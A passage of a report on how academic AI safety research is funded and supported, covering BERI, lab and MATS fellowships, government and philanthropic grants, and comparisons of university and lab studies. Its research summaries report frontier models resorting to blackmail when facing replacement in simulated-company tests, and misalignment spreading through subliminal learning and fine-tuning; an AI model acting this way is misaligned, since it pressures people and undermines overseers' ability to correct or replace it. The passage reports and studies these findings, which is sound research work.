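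Open Philanthropy gave BERI a separate grant of $250,000 solely to hire machine learning research engineers, temporarily or permanently, to work with CHAI. After talking to professors and students, Open Philanthropy believed the centre could make more progress with more engineering support. At the average industry salary for men in the payroll study (about $158,000), the grant would have paid one person for roughly a year and a half, before benefits.

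The support later extended to junior researchers. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records a grant of $1.05 million over two years to cover stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns.

Other university groups have received much smaller sums through BERI. Open Philanthropy recommended $59,400 for Anca Dragan's lab at Berkeley and $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. The second grant, at $10,000 a year, was too small to pay an engineer's salary, but it could cover travel or API credits that would be slow to buy through a university.

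### Evidence that BERI helps

Most of BERI's published figures measure its activity. On its 2026 home page, it claims more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017, over 150 collaborations and over 550 people supported. These totals include projects outside universities for which BERI is the legal and financial home, so they don't show how much university groups received. In about 2023, BERI reported having provided over $6 million of support for university projects. In early 2024, it was working with 37 university groups and had two full-time core staff.

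The best evidence of its effect comes from a survey that BERI ran in January 2022. It wrote to 58 people from its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied anonymously. On average, they reported that:

- 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise.
- 54 percent would have happened more slowly or taken more of their own time.
- 1 percent became slower or more difficult because of BERI.

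BERI made little difference to the remaining projects, about 10 percent. One respondent valued its help with processes that were otherwise "incredibly painful or impossible".

These results probably overstate BERI's effect. BERI mostly surveyed people it had helped recently, and respondents may have wanted the free service to continue. They also had to guess what would have happened without it. But even if BERI had made no difference to any of the 30 people who didn't reply, the average share of projects that depended on it would still be about 17 percent.

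The survey is less informative about research output, because a "project" could be a study or a workshop. It also didn't cover how many hours BERI had saved. In 2017, BERI planned to track hours saved and interruptions prevented, but to share the results only with funders. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether paying BERI saves more research time than paying the university for another administrator.

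### What the workaround costs

The university's salary bands, pension and grievance procedures don't normally apply to someone who works in a university group but is on BERI's payroll, and that person may need special permission to use the campus cluster. Two-month trials help BERI find good contractors but give them little job security. A charity that hires quickly through people it knows is also more likely to overlook good candidates outside that circle, which advertising a job is partly meant to prevent.

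Support can also end when a researcher moves. One survey respondent no longer qualified for BERI's help after leaving an organisation and had to transfer operations to another one.

BERI depends on a few donors. According to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it had received about $17 million by July 2022. About 70 percent of that came from three donors: the investor Jaan Tallinn (more than $7 million), Open Philanthropy (more than $3.3 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (more than $1.6 million). If one of them stopped giving, several universities could lose their extra staff at once.

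The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also gave BERI $100,000. After FTX collapsed, BERI returned all its FTX money in a settlement. That was a small part of BERI's income, but a group that relied on a similar grant to pay an engineer could have been in serious trouble.

The university also knows less about what happens in its own laboratories. BERI has a conflict-of-interest policy, publishes its tax filings, and lists audited accounts for most years up to 2023 on its *Transparency* page. But it names donors only with their permission, so a department may not know whose money pays someone who works there. Professors must still follow research ethics rules, and federal agencies require applicants to disclose outside support, including in-kind help. These safeguards depend on professors reporting arrangements that the purchasing and personnel offices never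 see.

Some of BERI's early work made up for a shortage of university staff rather than getting round a rule. Gianna Kone, an administrator at Berkeley, wrote after the CHAI conference that BERI could fill the gap between the department's working hours and the centre's needs. A university with enough administrators could do that itself, but it would need overhead payments or other funding to employ them.

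## Fellowships and grants for safety research

A charity like BERI can hire an engineer for a research group, but the group still has to find money for salaries and computing. Fellowships provide a stipend, a computing budget, a mentor and a deadline together. A doctoral student gets these separately, from a department, a cluster queue, a supervisor and a conference calendar, and a problem with any of them can stall the work. Research grants usually go to a university instead of a person, so the researcher keeps an academic job but has to deal with the university's procedures.

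### What fellows receive

More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025. According to Anthropic, mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities. Each fellow chooses one, shapes it with the mentor and works on it for four months, aiming to publish a paper or another public result. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, or about $65,000 over four months. That is slightly more than the National Institutes of Health's starting stipend for a full year of postdoctoral work in fiscal 2025.

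The Anthropic Fellows Program used to pay much less. Anthropic offered the first fellows $2,100 a week for six months, and a research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month (*Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program*). The fellows shared that budget, so one could spend more in a month when another spent less.

OpenAI has a similar pilot program, the Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows get a monthly stipend, API credits and a mentor at the company, and they must produce a substantial output such as a paper or dataset. They do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with public APIs and open models, so both groups study much the same models as a professor with a paid account. Their advantage over the professor is a mentor at the company who may know which questions matter for its next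 models.

MATS, an independent nonprofit, runs the largest mentoring programme in the field. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows on the 12-week summer programme received $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a dedicated research manager. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a computing budget twice as large for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

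| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing budget | Computing per working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, first terms | 6 months | $2,100 a week | About $10,000 a month | $480 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | $700 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week and housing | $1,000 a week | $200 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week and housing | $2,000 a week | $400 |
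| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Almost 5 months | Monthly stipend | API credits and other resources | Varies |

Getting a fellowship takes months. OpenAI closed applications on 3 May, promised answers by 25 July and started the programme in mid-September, 19 weeks after the deadline. MATS applicants for winter 2027 also wait 19 weeks between the deadline and the first day. Anthropic now accepts applications continuously, with an 18 October cut-off for its January cohort. A student who needs GPUs next month would do better to request a start-up award from the American research cloud. But once a fellowship starts, the fellow can buy computing without writing another proposal.

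Most applicants are rejected. Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000 applicants. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or 5.5 percent.

### What $700 a day buys

Anthropic's $15,000 a month comes to about $700 per working day, assuming 21 working days a month. By August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day. A fellow who used agents at the same rate and paid public prices would spend $12,600 a month on them, leaving $2,400 for experiments.

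At the reserved cloud price used in earlier sections, about $1.86 per A100-hour, $2,400 would rent fewer than two A100s for a month, and the whole $15,000 would rent 11. Short rentals usually cost more, so both numbers are somewhat high. The honesty experiment, with its six training runs of a one-billion-parameter model, would cost about $19,000. Over four months, a fellow who used no agents could pay for it three times, but one who spent as much on agents as the median OpenAI researcher could pay for only half of it.

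Few fellows would divide the money that way. An open-weight assistant such as GLM-5.2 could do the same volume of work for about $1,800 a month, leaving more than $13,000 for experiments. Fellows whose experiments only involve sending questions to a model may hardly need GPUs. The budget is tightest for fellows who want to train models and also run many agents that try different approaches to the analysis.

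The comparison with OpenAI also leaves out most of what an employee can use, because the $600 covers only AI output. An employee's training runs use the company's GPUs, whereas a fellow has to pay for every experiment from the same $15,000.

The fellow still has more compute than a typical academic project, which has roughly four A100s. Renting those for a month would cost about $5,400 at the same price. The fellow has almost three times that amount, can spend it on whichever chips or models suit the experiment, and doesn't have to wait in a campus queue.

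### What fellows have produced

Over 65 percent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship. One of the best-known results is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. The fellows gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misalignment spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student were built on the same base model.

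Other fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Another group released tools that outsiders can use to trace some of the internal steps a supported model takes towards an answer.

A university group with enough money could have attempted any of these projects, since none required training a frontier model. That suggests the fellowships are productive mainly because they combine money, supervision and uninterrupted time. The company connection matters more after an experiment succeeds. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of attack on a model's safeguards using only a few examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its deployed models. A doctoral student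 with the same idea would have had to publish it and hope a company adopted it.

The apparent fall in the publication rate may not be real. Anthropic's advertisement for the 2026 cohorts gave the rate as over 80 percent, but a later version, which the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* reproduces, attributes that figure to just one of the earlier cohorts. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and a survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025 shows how much this matters. Between 64 and 100 percent of respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 7.1 had published something, compared with 40 and 33 percent from the two newest cohorts.

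MATS has run for longer and has published more about its results. By the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme, its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, which had received over 7,400 citations. About 80 percent of alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10 percent have co-founded organisations in the field, including Apollo Research.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* also found a figure of about 80 percent, based on more than 600 profiles that its author checked by hand. This is only a rough check, because the profiles came from nine fellowships, including MATS and several in policy, and some belonged to current fellows. The analysis also found that over 10 percent of fellows had gone on to do another fellowship, which its author thought was inefficient. This repetition suggests that some people finish a fellowship without finding a permanent job.

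These figures don't measure what the fellows would have done otherwise. A programme that accepts one applicant in 18, or one in 60, chooses people who were likely to do well anyway. The 123 people in the MATS alumni survey chose to answer it, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni. When they explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Much of the benefit therefore came from being easier to hire, which helps the fellow but doesn't necessarily increase the total amount of research.

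MATS could produce much better evidence from its own records. Mentors rank the applicants they review, and those just below the cut-off go on a waiting list. Comparing the careers of the last people admitted with those of the first people left out would remove most of the difference in ability between the two groups.

### The Alignment Project

Grants can support the same kinds of research while the researcher stays at a university. In February 2026, the Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

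The institute's announcement gives no total for universities, but two of the three projects it describes belong to professors. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, work that needs little hardware. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. They need computing power to find out whether it works at a meaningful scale. The third project is at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded.

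The project had up to £5 million in cloud credits to give out when it launched in 2025, according to DIGIT. It does not supply engineers, but its cash grants can pay for one, as well as postdocs and doctoral students. The computing Nvidia has promised for British safety research, by contrast, comes with no money for salaries.

The application process also wastes less of researchers' time than a typical grant competition. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest, and can do so before their university approves it. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals, and a member of its research staff then spent about four weeks helping each team improve its plan and budget. The roughly 700 rejected applicants did not have to write a full proposal.

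The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 and scheduled decisions for November, but the awards were not announced until February 2026. That was more than five months after the deadline, not much less than the 6.5 months that NSF applicants waited on average in fiscal 2025, though some winners may have heard privately before the announcement.

Money then arrives monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones, so the university has to cover the first costs itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out other conditions that matter to academics:

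- The grant cannot buy equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, so a group can rent GPUs but can't build up its own cluster.
- It can pay a doctoral student during the project but is not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate.
- If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.
- Any restrictions on publication depend on the funder and the project.

Projects last a year by default. Applicants complained that the two weeks between signing the agreement and starting work were too short to recruit anyone, and the institute replied that applicants could include hiring time in their plans. Without that allowance, a university that took four months to hire a postdoc would lose a third of a one-year project.

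Some grants provide much longer support. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany (2026) will use its award to employ five full-time researchers for two years. They are studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them and how to prevent this from distorting the results. In Canada, Amii (2026) reports that two of its researchers received $165,000 each for one year, with specialised computing and the option of a second year. One of them, Bei Jiang, is adapting statistical methods from other fields to measure failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

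It is too early to judge the research, because most projects of the default length would still be running in December 2026. But the funding has already been less regular than researchers had reason to expect. In February, the UK AI Security Institute and the government both announced that a second round would open in the summer. By August, the institute had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had planned to keep a postdoc with money from the next round would have had to find other funding.

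The institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which it opened in March 2025 for academics and nonprofits. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives the time from application to decision as eight to ten weeks. The institute decides case by case whether to provide computing as well.

### Philanthropic and company grants

Schmidt Sciences offers larger and longer grants. Its 2026 call, Science of Trustworthy AI, had one tier of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million, both for one to three years. Applications were due on 17 May and decisions were promised in the summer, so applicants could expect to wait at most about four months. Schmidt Sciences said it created the programme partly because research needs sustained support. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* explains that large projects require substantial computing,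 time and several kinds of expertise, and that research capacity is not keeping up with the deployment of new systems.

The programme also addresses the shortage of engineers. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, the call offered software engineering support, and applicants could request either money for computing or time on Schmidt Sciences' own GPUs. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* also lists API credits with frontier model developers. A professor who received all of this would have most of what a fellow gets, for up to nine times as long, without leaving the university.

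Schmidt Sciences pays indirect costs of no more than 10 percent, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a separate 2026 call. That is below the 15 percent cap that courts blocked for federal grants. The low limit leaves more of the donor's money for research, but universities have to cover the rest of their overhead, such as buildings and administrators.

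Private grants also involve university paperwork. In *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*, the University at Albany gave its researchers a deadline of 8 May, nine days before the funder's, and asked them to fill in a form to be assigned an administrator.

Schmidt money reaches universities beyond those with the most famous AI departments. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists a $500,000 award to faculty members Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin for a project on AI safety, and a $92,364 award to their colleague Sachin Kumar to study language models. The larger award could support a small team, while the smaller might pay for a postdoc for a year.

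Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project's first round alone was more than twice that amount. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds, called Coefficient Giving the largest philanthropic funder in the area. Some of Coefficient Giving's support for universities goes through other organisations, such as BERI for groups at Berkeley.

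FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, received another $12 million from Open Philanthropy to distribute to academics and independent researchers. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley to study how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than any human. In *Grantmaking*, FAR.AI says it could consider only people nominated by established experts because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more applications, though it planned public calls. Nomination spares researchers from writing a long proposal, but it favours those who already know established experts.

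A shortage of grant reviewers may become a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Notes to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* record that Longview, a philanthropic adviser, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026. Not all of this money is for alignment or for universities, but giving away that much requires reviewers who can tell a good technical proposal from a fashionable one, and many qualified people are busy with their own research.

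AI companies also give grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. In one round, the fund received over 100 proposals and supported work at the University of Illinois and the University of Toronto, among others. Thinking Machines Lab, which makes open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service, Tinker. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites any safety project on open-weight models that the credits would speed up. The maximum award is 50 times the usual credit award from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the credits cover fine-tuning just as OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service.

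| Scheme | Award | Length | Computing | Engineers | Deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months | Cloud and API credits | Grant can pay their salaries | About 5 months |
| AISI Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Varies | Case by case | No separate support | 8 to 10 weeks (planned) |
| Schmidt Sciences | Up to $5 million | 1 to 3 years | Money or GPU time, and API credits | Software engineering support | Up to 4 months (planned) |

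### Whether universities lose people

Anthropic uses its fellowship partly to recruit staff. The advertisement for the 2026 cohorts lists interest in a full-time job at the company as one sign of a good candidate, and states that over 40 percent of earlier fellows received an offer. By autumn 2026, Anthropic reported that over 35 percent of past fellows had joined it to work full-time on safety. If that share applies to all 200 fellows, the company has gained about 70 researchers.

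To a university, this can look like a loss of talent. A doctoral student who joins Anthropic after a four-month fellowship will not finish the thesis, teach undergraduates or show the next student how the group's code works. The mentor has also had four months to assess the student, which no university hiring committee gets. The fellowship pays more than most academic jobs, so even a student who plans to return has a reason to reconsider.

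The more favourable view is that many fellows would never have worked on AI safety in a university. Universities lose nothing, for example, if a security engineer leaves a bank to study how models resist attack. The first announcement was aimed at technical people who wanted to move into the field but didn't know how. Anthropic does not require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and it reports successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity.

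MATS's selection rules seem to put newcomers at a disadvantage. Research skill makes up half of an applicant's score on the empirical track, and MATS multiplies that half by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant but by 0.6 if it is distant. Two applicants with identical marks would therefore finish 20 percent apart if one had directly relevant experience and the other had distant experience. This is sensible for a 12-week programme, but it favours people already close to the field, many of whom presumably come from universities.

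To decide between these views, we would need to know what fellows did before they applied. Suppose half of the 70 fellows who joined Anthropic came from universities. About 20 percent of new AI PhDs stayed in academia in 2022, so perhaps seven of those 35 would have had academic careers. On these assumptions, most of the 35 would have gone to industry anyway, and the fellowship mainly affected which company they joined and whether they worked on safety there. The loss to universities would be larger if fellows were unusually good candidates for academic jobs, or if many left before finishing their degrees.

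That last effect could be valuable if people stay in safety work. In a 2024 survey described in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, only three alumni of the full programme said they were working on AI capabilities, two of them on pre-training teams at Anthropic.

Universities can also benefit when fellows return. A student may come back with a paper, better skills with the tools and a contact at the company who can ask for an exemption when a filter blocks an experiment. The University of Chicago's graduate office advertises the Anthropic fellowship to its own students, so it apparently sees some benefit in the programme. But fellows must work 40 hours a week, which normally means taking leave, and Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them. Many international students would therefore find it easier to join MATS, which can sponsor visas.

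The MATS Residency, a newer programme for experienced researchers, may compete more strongly with universities. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for six to 24 months, and residents pursue their own research agendas with no preset limit on computing. The average academic AI researcher earned $87,000 in 2021. Universities have long been able to pay less because they let researchers choose their own questions, and the residency offers that freedom at close to an industry salary. However, it takes at most 30 people a year, and they have to find another job within two years.

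## How far missing support limits what universities contribute

Universities publish more safety papers than frontier labs, despite their shortages of hardware, access and staff. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which compared five AI companies with six American universities, counted 795 academic papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, against 383 corporate ones. These counts are only limited evidence that missing support does little harm, because they depend on what qualifies as a safety paper and who gets the credit, and no count can include research that companies don't publish.

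### What the counts include and miss

The universities' lead shrinks if each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors. Safety then made up 12 percent of the universities' papers on generative AI (about 430 papers) and 16 percent of the companies' (about 250). Google DeepMind published more than any of the six universities.

The researchers searched a public database for terms such as "language model", added papers and posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, and used a language model to sort the results. They missed some important work. OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, but their data includes only an earlier version with no citations. Counting those citations would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. The study also left out Cambridge, Oxford and Toronto because it covered only six American universities.

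"Safety and reliability" also covers much more than alignment, including bias and factual errors. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used a similarly broad definition and found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Gender bias and data poisoning were among the prominent themes. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the biggest producers, but Google produced the largest number of highly cited articles. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) used a narrower definition and found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, less than one per company per month.

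Authors with two affiliations also make it harder to credit papers to universities. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) has six authors. Three belong to the nonprofit Geodesic Research, and one of them is also at Cambridge. Of the other three, one is at Oxford, one is at the UK AI Security Institute and one is independent. If every affiliation counts, Cambridge and Oxford get a paper each. If only each author's first affiliation counts and the authors share the credit equally, Oxford gets a sixth of a paper and Cambridge gets nothing.

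This matters because people who move between institutions connect much of the field. In *What holds AI safety together?*, social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers they had picked by hand. Authors with several affiliations made up less than 10 percent of all authors but more than 60 percent of the quarter who most often linked other authors. Frontier labs published the most papers per institution but collaborated less widely than leading universities. One reader objected that the list might omit many papers from fellowship programmes such as MATS, which alone had contributed to about 185. The students agreed that fellows who list their graduate programme could make universities look more central than they are.

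The most serious gap is access to unpublished lab research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found signs that companies and universities both published less in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. Anthropic is a clearer example. In May 2026, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) described new alignment training methods that the company had used on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026, Tice and colleagues had published a paper on whether documents about well-behaved AI improve a model's conduct, using Opus 4.5 to write test questions. Anthropic had already adopted a version of the idea they were testing.

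### What four projects required

Individual projects give better evidence than paper counts of what support makes possible. The table covers three with university authors and one from Anthropic.

| Project | Models studied | Hardware | Authors | Other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character training (2025) | Three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | Amount not stated | 4, at Cambridge, MATS, the Allen Institute for AI and Anthropic | Support from MATS and a UK doctoral training centre |
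| Removing text about biological threats (2025) | Several 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch | 80 H100s for a day and a half to filter the data, plus the training itself | 10, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford | GPUs from CoreWeave, time on Isambard and help with hardware faults |
| Adding documents about AI (2026) | 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch | About 20,000 H100-hours per full run | 6, at Geodesic, Cambridge, Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and independent | Time on Isambard, free training software and stories from a partner |
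| Retraining Claude (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and their base models | Amount not stated | 11, writing on Anthropic's blog | Anthropic's own training data, environments and tests |

The character training project was the most typical of university work. AI companies use character training to shape a chatbot's personality and apparent values, but they don't publish the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They wrote roughly ten statements describing a character, such as a caring or sarcastic assistant, and had a larger model answer as that character. They then trained a small model to prefer those answers to its own. Finally, they had the small model write about itself and hold conversations with itself, and trained it on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

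They did this for 11 characters on each of three models. When the models were told to stop role-playing, the trained characters held up better than characters that came only from a prompt. A lab could easily have run the same experiments, and some had presumably done similar work in private. The team's main contribution was a method that anyone can examine. More hardware would still have helped, because limited computing kept the team to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

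*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) also gave details that companies had withheld. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pre-training data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. The researchers removed text related to biological threats and trained models on what remained. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with existing safeguards. A lab could have done this too, but a typical university group could not, because filtering the data alone took about 2,900 GPU-hours, a month's work for four GPUs.

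### A university-linked study and a lab study of similar questions

The project by Tice and colleagues is a real counterpart of the honesty experiment used as an example in earlier sections. They compared four models:

- One learned from ordinary web text.
- One learned from text without most discussion of AI.
- One had extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1 percent of its training data.
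- One had the same proportion of documents about AI systems behaving well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. On questions related to the added documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent for the filtered model, 51 percent for the one with bad examples and 9 percent for the one with good examples. The good examples also cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent on questions that no added document covered.

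The team reused an unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues had released, which saved most of one training run. The other three runs needed about 60,000 H100-hours, which would take 625 days on four H100s or about 11 hours on all of Isambard-AI. Even with that machine, the team did not have enough compute to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

The large training runs also led to a method that needs much less compute. Adding the good examples in an extra billion tokens of training at the end worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After further training to make the models useful as assistants, the misalignment rate was 15.2 percent when the examples were added at the end and 13.2 percent when they were added throughout. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, training on the extra billion tokens takes about 40 H100-hours. A student with four H100s could do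 it in about ten hours, using the models that Tice and colleagues released.

Kutasov and colleagues started with a problem in a commercial product, Claude's use of blackmail in the simulated-company tests described in the previous section. They trained Claude on about 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this reduced the average misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on better-reasoned responses reduced it to about 3 percent, and adding more of them reduced it to about 1 percent. The team got a similar result with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems together reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

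A university group could have created the advice conversations and fine-tuned an open-weight model on them, but it could not have diagnosed Claude's problem. Anthropic's researchers diagnosed it using the base model and their knowledge of its later training, which had included almost no safety examples involving tools. They also showed that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning in environments that the company uses for its products. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may get different results because their models and training systems differ.

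Neither study could have replaced the other. Tice and colleagues trained matching models from scratch, so they could isolate the effect of the documents, and outsiders can check their work. But their models were too weak for tests involving tools or long tasks, and the team did not use the kinds of reinforcement learning now common at frontier labs. Kutasov and colleagues tested capable models under realistic training conditions, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude.

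Research on emergent misalignment is similarly divided. Researchers outside OpenAI made the original finding using the company's paid fine-tuning service, so a well-funded academic group could have made it, but explaining it requires deeper access. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, but nobody outside OpenAI can run that test on GPT-4o.

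Subliminal learning is the transfer of traits through unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers studied open-weight models and could not confirm that the original results on OpenAI's models had the same cause.

### Whether useful research needs a frontier lab

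Anca Dragan left Berkeley for Google DeepMind because she thought frontier safety research needs a lab's data, computing and budget. Her reason reflects a common argument that the most important failures appear in the most capable models, so any remedy must work within the process that trains those models. Universities have neither the models nor the training process, so proponents expect their work to matter less and less.

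The claim about capable models is partly right. In the replication of emergent misalignment described earlier, only two large models showed the effect reliably, and Tice and colleagues could not test their small models for sabotage. But outsiders can also study larger models. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, so a group with enough GPUs can examine abilities that were new at the frontier about a year earlier, but not newer ones.

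A remedy eventually has to work in a lab's training process, but researchers can discover it elsewhere. Adding documents to the training data requires no new algorithm, so a company can easily try it. The best reply to Dragan's argument is therefore that outsiders can find causes and candidate remedies in open models and leave the full-scale test to a lab. The weakness is that a company has to take an interest, and outsiders may never learn whether it tried the idea or, if it failed, why.

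The remaining premise, that universities lack the necessary tools, is truer of a typical university group than of universities as a whole. Researchers with time on a national supercomputer have trained models from scratch. But none of the three university-linked projects had a frontier lab's reinforcement learning environments, and more GPUs would not provide them.

### Whether ideas and people are scarcer than hardware

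A more optimistic view is that theory, measurement and experiments on small models suit universities well, and that good ideas and skilled people are harder to find than GPUs. Chen and colleagues come close to this view, concluding that powerful hardware is neither necessary nor sufficient for an influential paper. Of the fifth of papers with the most GPU capacity, 85.5 percent were not among the most cited tenth. Researchers in the CSET survey ranked talent above computing, which supports the claim about people.

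In the same data, papers with the best hardware were still about 60 percent more likely than the others to reach the most cited tenth (14.5 percent compared with 9.1 percent). *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* also found that more GPUs were associated with higher acceptance rates at leading conferences, though it warns that an institution's reputation and contacts may explain some of this. Neither study examines alignment papers separately, and citation counts are a poor measure of whether a result made any model safer.

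Delaney and colleagues offer a more specific reason for optimism. They identified areas where companies published little and had weak incentives to do more. One was "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. Another was the risks that arise when several AI systems interact. Much of this work depends more on ideas than on hardware. They also listed model organisms, models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Anthropic has since published research on auditing such models, so companies may later fill the gaps they leave.

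The best objection to this view is that people are part of the support universities lack. A professor who needs a postdoc more than a cluster still needs money to offer a salary that competes with industry. The view is therefore a poor reason to cut a budget, though it is a good reason not to spend all of it on GPUs.

Small experiments can also give the wrong answer, as the replication of emergent misalignment showed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found that only 13.3 percent of the papers it examined focused on pre-training, where hardware matters most. As with the CSET survey, the share may be low partly because researchers never proposed some projects.

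### Whether independence is the main contribution

Some academics think universities matter most because they don't sell the systems they study. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Frazier and Bharat Chandar of Stanford worry that expertise is collecting in a "Silicon Tower" whose staff use models months ahead of the public ones. If professors and students keep leaving for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

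This position assumes that companies have reasons to avoid some questions, that academics are freer to ask them, and that company support can reduce that freedom. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* provides some evidence about which questions each group studies. It found 53 academic papers on misinformation and related abuses and 8 from companies, a much larger gap than in generative AI research overall. On hallucinations, coding errors and other failures of accuracy, the counts were almost equal, with 28 academic papers and 24 from companies. Commercial incentives could explain both results, since customers want accurate answers, but the counts are small and come from keyword searches.

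Companies publish embarrassing results, but they decide when to publish and what to include. Anthropic reported that its own models resorted to blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues explained how the company's safety training had fallen short. Anthropic released this fuller explanation after it had started using a remedy, whereas a professor who found the same problem could publish at once.

The best reply to the argument from independence is that an independent researcher with no access has little to examine. To address this, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* recommends giving verified academics limited samples of records from deployed systems, with deeper access for accredited auditors. It also describes an influence on universities from outside companies, arguing that concern about existential risk steered corporate research towards alignment and then spread to academic centres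 such as CHAI. Whether or not that was good, a field that relies on a few like-minded donors can neglect questions just as one that relies on companies can.

### How company money and access affect research

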